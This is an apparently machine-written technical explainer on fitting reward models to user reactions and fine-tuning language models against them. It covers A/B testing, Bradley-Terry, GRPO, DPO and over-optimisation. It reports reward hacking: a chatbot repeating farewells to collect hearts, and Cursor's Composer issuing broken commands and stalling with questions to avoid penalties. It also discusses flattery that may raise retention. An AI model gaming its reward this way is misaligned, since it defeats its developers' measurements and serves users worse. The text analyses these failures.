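# Learned reward models as surrogates for product metrics in language model fine-tuning

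## Product metrics, A/B tests and why a surrogate is used

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller amount of material, or against a score, until it answers in the way their product requires. The model being fine-tuned is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses to a given conversation, and fine-tuning shifts those probabilities.

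Companies that run chatbots, or that use language models to write advertisements, often want to fine-tune the models for commercial goals, such as getting people to click more, come back the next week, or use the product on more days. Training cannot optimize these metrics directly, so the companies train a second model to predict how users will react and fine-tune the language model to score well on that prediction. The second model is a surrogate for users' actual behaviour. It is usually a reward model, which takes a context and a response and returns one number.

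### Metrics, signals and experiments

A product metric is an aggregate statistic of user behaviour that a company wants to raise. Common examples are click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click), retention (the share of users still active after a set time) and days active per week. Kohavi, Tang and Xu set two requirements for such a metric in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. A company must be able to measure it within the length of an experiment, and must have reason to believe that it drives the company's long-term goals.

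*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of its two main metrics is "engagement breadth", the share of test days on which a user engaged, averaged over all users, so it doesn't score individual messages.

A user signal, by contrast, is one recorded reaction to one response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it as a function that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each pair of context and response. Their examples include a thumbs-up, a heart, and whether the user continues the conversation. Some metrics, such as the heart rate, are simple averages of signals. Retention instead depends on everything that happened to a user over days or weeks, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term outcomes are much harder to model than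 a reaction to a single reply.

To find out whether a new model raises a metric, companies run an A/B test. They assign users at random to two groups, give the control group the current version and the test group the new one, and compare the metric. Nie and colleagues typically give each group 10 per cent of traffic and read the result after a week. They report it as lift, the relative change against the control group:

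$$\text{lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{metric in the test group}}{\text{metric in the control group}} - 1\right)\ \text{per cent}$$

If control users are active on 2.00 days a week and test users on 2.10, the lift is 5 per cent.

Random assignment matters because correlations in logs of ordinary use can be misleading. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users encounter more errors and also have more reason to stay, so the correlation isn't evidence that crashes keep customers. Random assignment spreads heavy users evenly across both groups, so heavy use can't explain a difference in cancellations between them.

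### Why the metric has no gradient

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers. The usual method computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which some quantity would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. This requires an unbroken chain of smooth mathematical steps from the weights to the quantity. Nie and colleagues call engagement metrics "inherently non-differentiable", meaning that no such chain exists for them.

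A product metric cannot be differentiated directly with respect to a language model's weights. The model's probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but the text a user reads consists of discrete tokens drawn from those probabilities, so a tiny change to a weight either leaves a drawn token as it was or replaces it with a different one. The user then reads the text and acts, perhaps the next day, and no one has a formula for how the text affects that action. Finally, the company combines the behaviour of thousands or millions of users into one figure for the whole model, which does not show which replies helped and which did harm.

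The break at the tokens is the least serious, because reinforcement learning works around it. As OpenAI describes the procedure, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This requires a fast rating for each of a great many responses, which an A/B test cannot provide. It does not require a derivative of the rating, so Nie and colleagues slightly misplace the difficulty when they write that their surrogates supply "differentiable rewards".

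Recorded user signals attach to single responses, but they exist only for replies that real users have already seen. During fine-tuning, the policy keeps producing new replies that nobody has reacted to. Reactions are scarce even for replies that users have seen. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 per cent of the Meta AI assistant's messages received a heart.

### What one measurement costs

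In principle, a company could test many variants of a model on users and keep the best, without using a surrogate. The obstacle is the amount of traffic that each reliable comparison needs.

The standard formula for the number of observations in each group, as Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, set it out, is

$$n = \frac{2\,\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

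Here σ² is the variance of a single observation and δ is the difference the test should be able to detect. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on how much error the company accepts. The first z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false alarm in one of twenty tests where there is no real difference. The second z is 0.84 for 80 per cent power, which means the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

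Take a reaction that users give to 0.1 per cent of messages, and a new model that raises the rate by 1 per cent in relative terms, from 0.100 to 0.101 per cent. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.001 × 0.999. The difference δ is 0.00001. Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 7.85}{(0.00001)^2} \approx 157\ \text{million messages in each group.}$$

The test needs so many messages mostly because the reaction is rare. For something that happens after half of all messages, detecting the same 1 per cent lift would take about 157,000 messages per group, a thousand times fewer. The number of messages needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the lift, so detecting a 10 per cent lift in the rare reaction takes only about 1.6 million per group. Small improvements therefore take far more messages to detect than large ones, which is a problem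 for a product that already works well and improves by small steps.

Even 157 million is too low in practice. The formula assumes independent observations, but companies assign users rather than messages to the two groups, and one person's messages are correlated because some people give hearts freely and most never do. Zhou and colleagues correct for this and find that the required sample can be several times larger. They mention an experiment at their own company that needed four weeks on 10 per cent of daily traffic, although the standard formula had estimated one.

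Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 A/B tests a year, typically lasting between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. That is plenty for deciding which finished changes to launch, but not nearly enough to steer training. The fine-tuning run that Han and colleagues describe took on the order of 10,000 update steps, each on a batch of 128 examples, and finished in one to two days. With a one-week A/B test after every step, it would have taken about 190 years.

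### The surrogate as a cheap predictor

To build a surrogate, the company collects users' reactions or judgements once and fits a model that predicts them from the text. It can then use the model to score any response, including one that no user has seen, without waiting for users to react. The next section describes how developers fit such a model and train against it.

Specialists in online experiments used the word "surrogate" earlier, with a slightly different meaning. For Sigerson and colleagues, a surrogate index is a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run measurements. For example, it might use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict the effect on daily active users after six months. Such predictions are useful because platforms care most about long-term outcomes that they cannot observe within a normal test. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) adds that a company's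 main metric often moves too little in an experiment to detect, so teams substitute a more sensitive one. However, the proxies that respond most readily in the short term tend to be worse at tracking the long-term metric.

These older surrogates help people choose among a handful of finished variants. A reward model is used in training, which generates a very large number of responses and moves the policy towards those that score highest. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. A predictor with a few bad errors may therefore work well for comparing two versions of a product but fail as a training target, because training will tend to move the policy towards responses the predictor overrates.

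### Three quantities and two gaps

Three quantities are in play, and discussions of engagement training easily run them together.

| Quantity | Example for a chatbot | How a company can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's score | Predicted probability that a user gives this reply a heart | By running the reward model on the reply |
| The product metric | Share of new users still active in their second week | By an A/B test over days or weeks |
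| What the metric is meant to stand for | Whether users are satisfied, or better off | Only indirectly, through surveys, expert review or studies of what happens to users |

OpenAI describes the link between the lower two rows in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company writes that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, using return as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to. It also acknowledges that an earlier update had made the model too agreeable, and that it needed better measures of long-term usefulness than whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

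The difference between the surrogate's score and the metric can be called the prediction gap. It arises when the reward model misjudges responses unlike those it learned from, when it predicts a signal (hearts) that is only loosely correlated with the metric (retention), or when the correlation reflects who the users are rather than how the replies affected them, as in the Office 365 example. A company can detect the gap by deploying the fine-tuned policy in an A/B test and checking whether the metric improves as the surrogate predicted.

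The distance between a metric and its purpose may be called the purpose gap. An A/B test on the metric cannot detect this gap, because the test measures only the metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports a classic case from Microsoft's search engine Bing. A bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on advertisements that looked relevant next to the bad results. Judged by those two metrics alone, the bug was an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as a better target, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

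A better metric or a longer test narrows the purpose gap. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as trashy or tabloid-style. According to Sigerson and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. They cited an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 per cent of cases. That analysis supports using short tests as a guide to longer ones, but it is not evidence about whether long-run watch time is good for viewers.

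With chatbots, there is some reason to expect a gap between the metric and the product's purpose that a longer test would not close. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their colleagues, with 2,405 participants. A single exchange with a flattering model made people up to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet people preferred the flattering models. If they also return to those models more often, retention will rise along with the harm. The study measured preferences and intentions, not return visits to a live product, and the experts cited in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a radio report on the same work, suggested only that flattery may keep people coming back.

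### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation is further training that raises the surrogate's score while the quantity it stands for levels off or falls. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on training language models from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but increases in its reward no longer bring it closer to the goal.

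The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A heart is decent evidence that a user liked a reply, but it becomes weaker evidence once a model is trained on hearts, because its replies have then been selected for getting them.

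Reward hacking is a learned behaviour that exploits an error in the reward. Meta AI users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the predicted rate of hearts, their model began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Those farewells might well have looked like an improvement in an A/B test that counted only hearts.

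## Fitting a reward model to user behaviour and training against it

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single number. They fit this model to recorded user reactions, freeze it, and then use its scores to train the policy. Below, x is the context (a conversation so far, or an advertisement to rewrite), y is a response, and r(x, y) is the score.

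### Predicting a yes-or-no reaction

The simplest data set is a log of replies, each marked 1 if the user gave some signal and 0 if not. Developers fit a binary classifier to it. The classifier produces a raw number u(x, y), and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. With s for the recorded signal, the loss that training tries to reduce is the binary cross-entropy:

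$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\,\big]$$

Suppose the classifier predicts a 20 per cent chance that a reply gets a heart. The loss is 1.61 if it does and 0.22 if it does not. Averaged over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency.

This method needs only ordinary logs with one response per context, so it suits chat products, where users normally see a single reply. Nie and colleagues fitted such classifiers to emoji reactions and to whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Han and colleagues used a million Meta AI replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled them until 10 per cent of the training examples had one. This raised the odds of a heart from about 1 to 999 in real traffic to 1 to 9 in the training set, so a classifier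 fitted to that set will overstate the odds roughly 111-fold unless corrected. The ranking of responses should stay the same, and most of the later steps use that ranking.

A zero in the log can mean that the user disliked the reply, liked it without tapping, or stopped reading. The log also doesn't show how the same user would have reacted to a different reply. Much of the variation in hearts comes from who is talking and about what, and a classifier lowers its loss by predicting that variation too, although the policy can't control either.

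### Predicting a rate

When thousands of people see the same text, as with an advertisement, the company has a rate for each text. It can then fit the reward model by pointwise regression, usually by minimising the squared difference between the score and the measured rate c:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - c\big)^2$$

Each text needs enough showings for c to be reliable. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) kept only texts with at least 2,000 showings. At a true click-through rate of 2.7 per cent, 2,000 showings produce about 54 clicks, and the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points. That is 13 per cent of the rate, more than enough to hide the difference between two decent wordings.

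Regression keeps the absolute level of the click rate, but much of that level depends on the picture, the audience and the industry rather than the wording. People react very differently to restaurants and real estate, for example. Jiang and colleagues tried regression and found that the resulting model was worse at ordering similar texts, which mattered more to them than predicting the rate accurately.

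### Learning from pairs

They chose instead the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Writing y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of a recorded comparison, the loss is

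$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The method needs two responses to the same context and a judgement of which is better. Advertisers on Facebook supplied such pairs by testing several wordings of one advertisement with the same picture and audience, which controlled for the effects of both. Chat users rarely see two replies to one message, so Nie and colleagues had annotators compare alternative replies.

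Pairwise data omits both the size of the difference between two responses and the absolute level of either. In the loss, a win for a text with a click-through rate of 3.0 per cent counts the same against one at 2.9 per cent as against one at 1.5 per cent. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt x to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so the data cannot determine that amount, and scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Nie and colleagues ran into this when they looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations generally scored lower, and role-play and romantic chats were over-represented fourfold.

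Jiang and colleagues use "pointwise" to mean regression on a rate, while Nie and colleagues use it for a Bradley-Terry model that scores each response separately. Nie and colleagues also have a joint model that reads two responses together and picks the better one. Because the joint model cannot score a single response, they use it for evaluation and train against the pointwise model's scores.

### Choosing among samples

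The least invasive way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The system generates n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and shows the user the one with the highest score. On average, that response falls at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the policy's own scores for the prompt, which is the 80th percentile for n = 4 and the 94th for n = 16. The gains shrink quickly as n grows, while the compute needed to generate text rises in proportion to n for every message.

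*The Tail and the Judge*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, observes that choosing the highest-scoring of n responses can fail because none of them is good or because the judge that scores them overrates a bad one. Increasing n makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the selection into training, so that the finished model needs only one draw per message. Nie and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm:

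1. Take a prompt from recent user traffic and pick the most suitable model from a pool of candidates.
2. Generate k responses and score each with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring response if its score reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise drop the prompt.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the responses kept, by raising the probability of each of their tokens.

Han and colleagues repeated a similar cycle throughout training, with four draws per prompt and a penalty on drift from the original model.

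The method is stable and simple because the last step is ordinary supervised training. However, it makes poor use of the scores, because the losing responses have no influence after the winner is chosen and a narrow winner counts as much as a clear one. The fixed threshold is also a poor fit for a Bradley-Terry reward. If scores aren't comparable between prompts, the threshold selects prompts as well as responses, and will tend to favour the kinds of conversation that score high whatever the reply.

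### Maximising reward with a penalty on drift

Reinforcement learning uses every score, low ones included. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

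The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this drift. Jiang and colleagues also subtracted a term for length, because their model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few lines. Write the reward as β log exp(r/β) and put everything under one logarithm:

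$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum Z(x) over all possible responses makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then becomes −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the best policy is π*.

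Under this formula, a small difference in score can change the policy a great deal. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer to a prompt 90 per cent of the time and a gushing one 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.5 and 0.8. Training multiplies the odds of the gushing answer by exp(0.3/β), which raises its share from 10 to 23 per cent at β = 0.3 and to 98 per cent at β = 0.05. The shift is the same if the 0.3 difference is entirely an error of the reward model. A KL penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward, but it does not distinguish the correct parts of the reward from the errors.

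Any term in the reward that depends only on x cancels in the normalisation, so the arbitrary level of Bradley-Terry scores does not affect the optimum. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, since the optimum only reweights responses the reference could already produce.

### Why the reward's value is enough

No one can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead adjust the policy's weights θ in small steps, each of which needs the gradient of the expected reward. The expected reward is a sum over responses of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on θ:

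$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This sum also runs over every possible text. However, the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting it turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

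Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's score. To estimate the right-hand side, the developers sample responses, multiply each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and average the results. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, whose gradients can be computed with standard backpropagation.

The reward enters this expression only as a number, without its derivative with respect to the text. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this kind of method works with any cost function that is easy to evaluate, including a black-box simulator. The phrase "differentiable rewards" is therefore loose. A reward model is differentiable with respect to its own weights, and developers rely on that when they fit it, but the policy update would work just as well with rewards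 from a lookup table or a panel of people entering numbers.

The surrogate adds speed and coverage. If every example in Han and colleagues' training run was the best of four draws, the run needed about five million scores within a day or two. Showing five million replies to real users would have produced about 5,000 hearts, and the reward for the other 99.9 per cent of replies would have been zero. The classifier immediately gives each reply a graded score, so it can distinguish a reply with a 0.12 per cent chance of a heart from one with a 0.10 per cent chance.

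### PPO, GRPO and one worked step

The raw gradient estimate is noisy. If all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and better responses gain only because it pushes them harder. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward reduces this noise without biasing the estimate. Probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero, and so does its product with b(x), which is constant for a given prompt. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response did than expected for that prompt.

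Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Jiang and colleagues used, obtains the baseline from a critic, an additional network that developers train alongside the policy to predict the reward. PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from one batch of samples. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the sample. PPO maximises

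$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where Â is the advantage and the clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response stops receiving any push from that sample once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. The ratio has a further use, which *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains: weighting by ρ makes samples from the old policy stand in for samples from the current one.

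Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5 and their deviations from it are −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. The squared deviations sum to 0.18, so the standard deviation is √(0.18/4) ≈ 0.212. Dividing the deviations by this gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. At the first update, ρ equals 1, so nothing is clipped. The update makes the fourth response's tokens more likely and the first response's tokens less likely, with a weight of 1.41 in each case, while the two middle responses contribute nothing. The KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

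*OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group size and on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, gives advantages of ±1.22 in this example.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences in reward when all four responses to a prompt are about equally good, and many of those differences will be noise. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, for example, produce exactly the same advantages as the scores above. *OR Else* puts a floor under the standard deviation, but this prevents the problem only when the scores are nearly identical. Choosing prompts whose scores vary widely also helps. Nie and colleagues do this, though their stated reason is that such prompts are the difficult ones.

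Some recent training methods omit the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, does so to let the policy explore more freely. The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward model is fitted to user reactions, because its predictions depend on the kinds of replies earlier models gave, whereas a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of which policy produced it.

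### DPO, which leaves out the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the closed-form optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the Z(x) terms cancel, since both responses share the same x. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

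Developers can minimise this DPO loss on a fixed file of comparisons, with no sampling and no separate reward model. The policy's log-ratios now serve as the surrogate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main drawback is that DPO can learn only from preferences, while policy-gradient methods accept any reward function. To use a heart classifier or a predicted click-through rate with DPO, developers must first use its scores to choose the preferred response in each pair.

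In online DPO, the current policy generates new responses and a reward model ranks them. Nie and colleagues compared it with GRPO in an A/B test, using the same starting model and data, and GRPO scored 1.52 per cent higher on engagement breadth. They think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the responses. One test of one product can't show which algorithm is better in general, and they write that other design choices can matter more than the choice of loss.

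### Training on live reactions

The policy gradient needs only a number for each response, so a company can in principle skip the surrogate and use users' reactions directly. Cursor does this with Tab, a model in its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

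Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, first considers the conventional alternative, a separate model that predicts acceptance and suppresses weak suggestions. GitHub's rival product Copilot appears to have worked that way in 2022, with a small regression on 11 features that blocked any suggestion scoring below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

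$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25 per cent. A policy that maximises this reward stays silent below that point, although no one has fitted a model of p. The reward in actual use also takes account of a suggestion's size and of the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The gradient formula holds only for responses from the current policy, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new model to users and collect their reactions. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28 per cent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, this suggests that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and that the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

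In March 2026 Cursor reported a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a five-hour cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs automatic tests for regressions, and deploys the result. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They write that the objective is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data, and that older data would raise the risk of over-optimisation.

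Cursor argues that live training removes the error of simulating a user. It also argues that live training makes reward hacking harder, because real people who want their work done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. The two hacks it reports only partly support that second claim. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. Cursor then began counting broken commands as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. In both cases the fault lay in the rules that turned behaviour into a reward, and such rules exist whether or not a learned reward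 model is used.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open re-creation of the Tab method, needs a rule just to label a user's reaction. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who reads for eleven seconds and then agrees is recorded as rejecting it. Training directly on real reactions removes the gap between predicted and actual reactions, but the signal still doesn't measure whether accepted suggestions make programmers more productive.

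Programs can also supply a reward without a surrogate. Cursor's post *Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes deleting a feature from a working codebase, asking the model to rebuild it, and using the existing tests as the reward. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in this setup too. There is no comparable test for whether a chatbot's reply will lead a user to return the following week.

### Why this does not extend to weekly retention

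Retention is a number, so the score-function gradient could use it as a reward. But each observation carries little information and takes a long time to arrive.

Cursor's users respond to a Tab suggestion within seconds, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of proposing an edit. With a two-hour cycle, Tab can be updated twelve times a day, whereas a reward that takes a week to observe allows only one update a week if each must wait for feedback on the last. Cursor could update more often on week-old data, but that data would come from policies it had already replaced.

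Attribution is harder still. Pressing Tab is a reaction to one suggestion. Someone who exchanges 50 messages with a chatbot and returns the following week has produced one outcome for all 50. The gradient estimate then multiplies the same reward by the sum of 50 separate terms:

$$R\,\sum_{t=1}^{50}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_t)$$

If a user comes back, training raises the probability of every reply they received, including the bad ones. These errors cancel out only over a very large number of users. Suppose that one kind of reply raises a user's chance of returning from 50.0 to 50.1 per cent. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, detecting that difference takes about 3.9 million users in each group. Detecting the difference between a kind of code suggestion that users accept 30 per cent of the time and one they accept 25 per cent of the time takes about 1,200 showings of each.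 Training doesn't have to settle every such comparison separately, but these figures give an idea of how much weaker the signal from return visits is.

Live exploration also exposes real users to bad responses, because the policy must try varied responses to learn which work. An unwanted code suggestion distracts the user for a moment, and the next update can follow within hours. With retention as the reward, a harmful change could run for a week before the first evidence against it appeared, and some users would have left by then.

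## What a surrogate predicts between and beyond its measurements

During fine-tuning, a reward model scores replies that no user has seen. Its scores are most reliable for replies that resemble those in its training data, and least reliable for unfamiliar replies that fine-tuning has selected for their high scores.

### Interpolation

Each recorded response gives the company a noisy measurement of an unknown function at one point. Fitting a model means choosing a curve that passes close to those points. Interpolation means using the curve to estimate values between them, and it works when the points are dense and the true function is smooth, so that similar inputs have similar values. For example, if the true function changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, its value half a unit from a measured point is within 0.05 of its value at that point.

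Text is not smooth in this sense if we compare it letter by letter. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" are almost the same string, but users would react to them very differently. A reward model built from a language model has an advantage because it already represents texts by something closer to their meaning.

Any log covers only a small part of what a model could write. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether a reply is long, asks a question or contains a joke, give about 1.07 billion combinations, about a thousand times the million replies in Han and colleagues' training set. Predictions for ordinary traffic can still be good, because most combinations rarely occur and the common ones have many examples.

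### Extrapolation in a toy case

Training moves the policy away from the replies that produced the data. Suppose that x is the amount of praise in a reply and that its true value to the user is f(x) = x − 0.1x². A little praise helps and a lot does harm, with the peak at x = 5. The company has measured only x = 0, 1 and 2, where f is 0, 0.9 and 1.6. The least-squares line through these points is

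$$\hat{f}(x) = 0.033 + 0.8\,x$$

Between 0 and 2 the line is never off by more than 0.07, so it would do extremely well on a test with fresh data from that range. The error is f̂(x) − f(x) = 0.1(x − 1)² − 0.067, which grows with the square of the distance from x = 1, the middle of the data.

| x | Line's prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 2.50 |
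| 8 | 6.43 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 0.00 |

Following the line helps at first, because the true value also rises until x = 5, where it is well above anything in the data. After that the score keeps climbing while the true value falls, and beyond x = 8 users are worse off than with the best reply the company had already measured. Extrapolation alone causes this over-optimisation, since the measurements in this example contain no noise.

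A penalty on distance, such as the KL term in fine-tuning, can stop the search in the right place, but that place can't be determined from the data. If training maximises the line minus 0.08x², it stops at x = 5, the true peak. With half that penalty, it stops at x = 10, where the true value is zero. All three measurements come from the range where more praise is better, and a straight line fitted to them shows no peak.

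A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem either. A parabola through the three points recovers f exactly only because f is a parabola and the measurements are perfect. If each measurement can be off by up to 0.05, the fitted parabola is still within 0.07 of f between 0 and 2. But its prediction at x = 10 can be off by about 8, because that prediction is 36 times the first measurement minus 80 times the second plus 45 times the third.

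### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if people take scores at face value and pick the option with the highest one, they should expect it to turn out worse than its score predicts. This holds even if every score is an unbiased estimate, because an option is more likely to score highest if the error in its score happens to be positive.

When three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows this overestimate falling to 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and to 0.07 when they lie three units apart. Several replies by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the overestimate from choosing the reply a reward model scores highest is usually near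 the top of this range.

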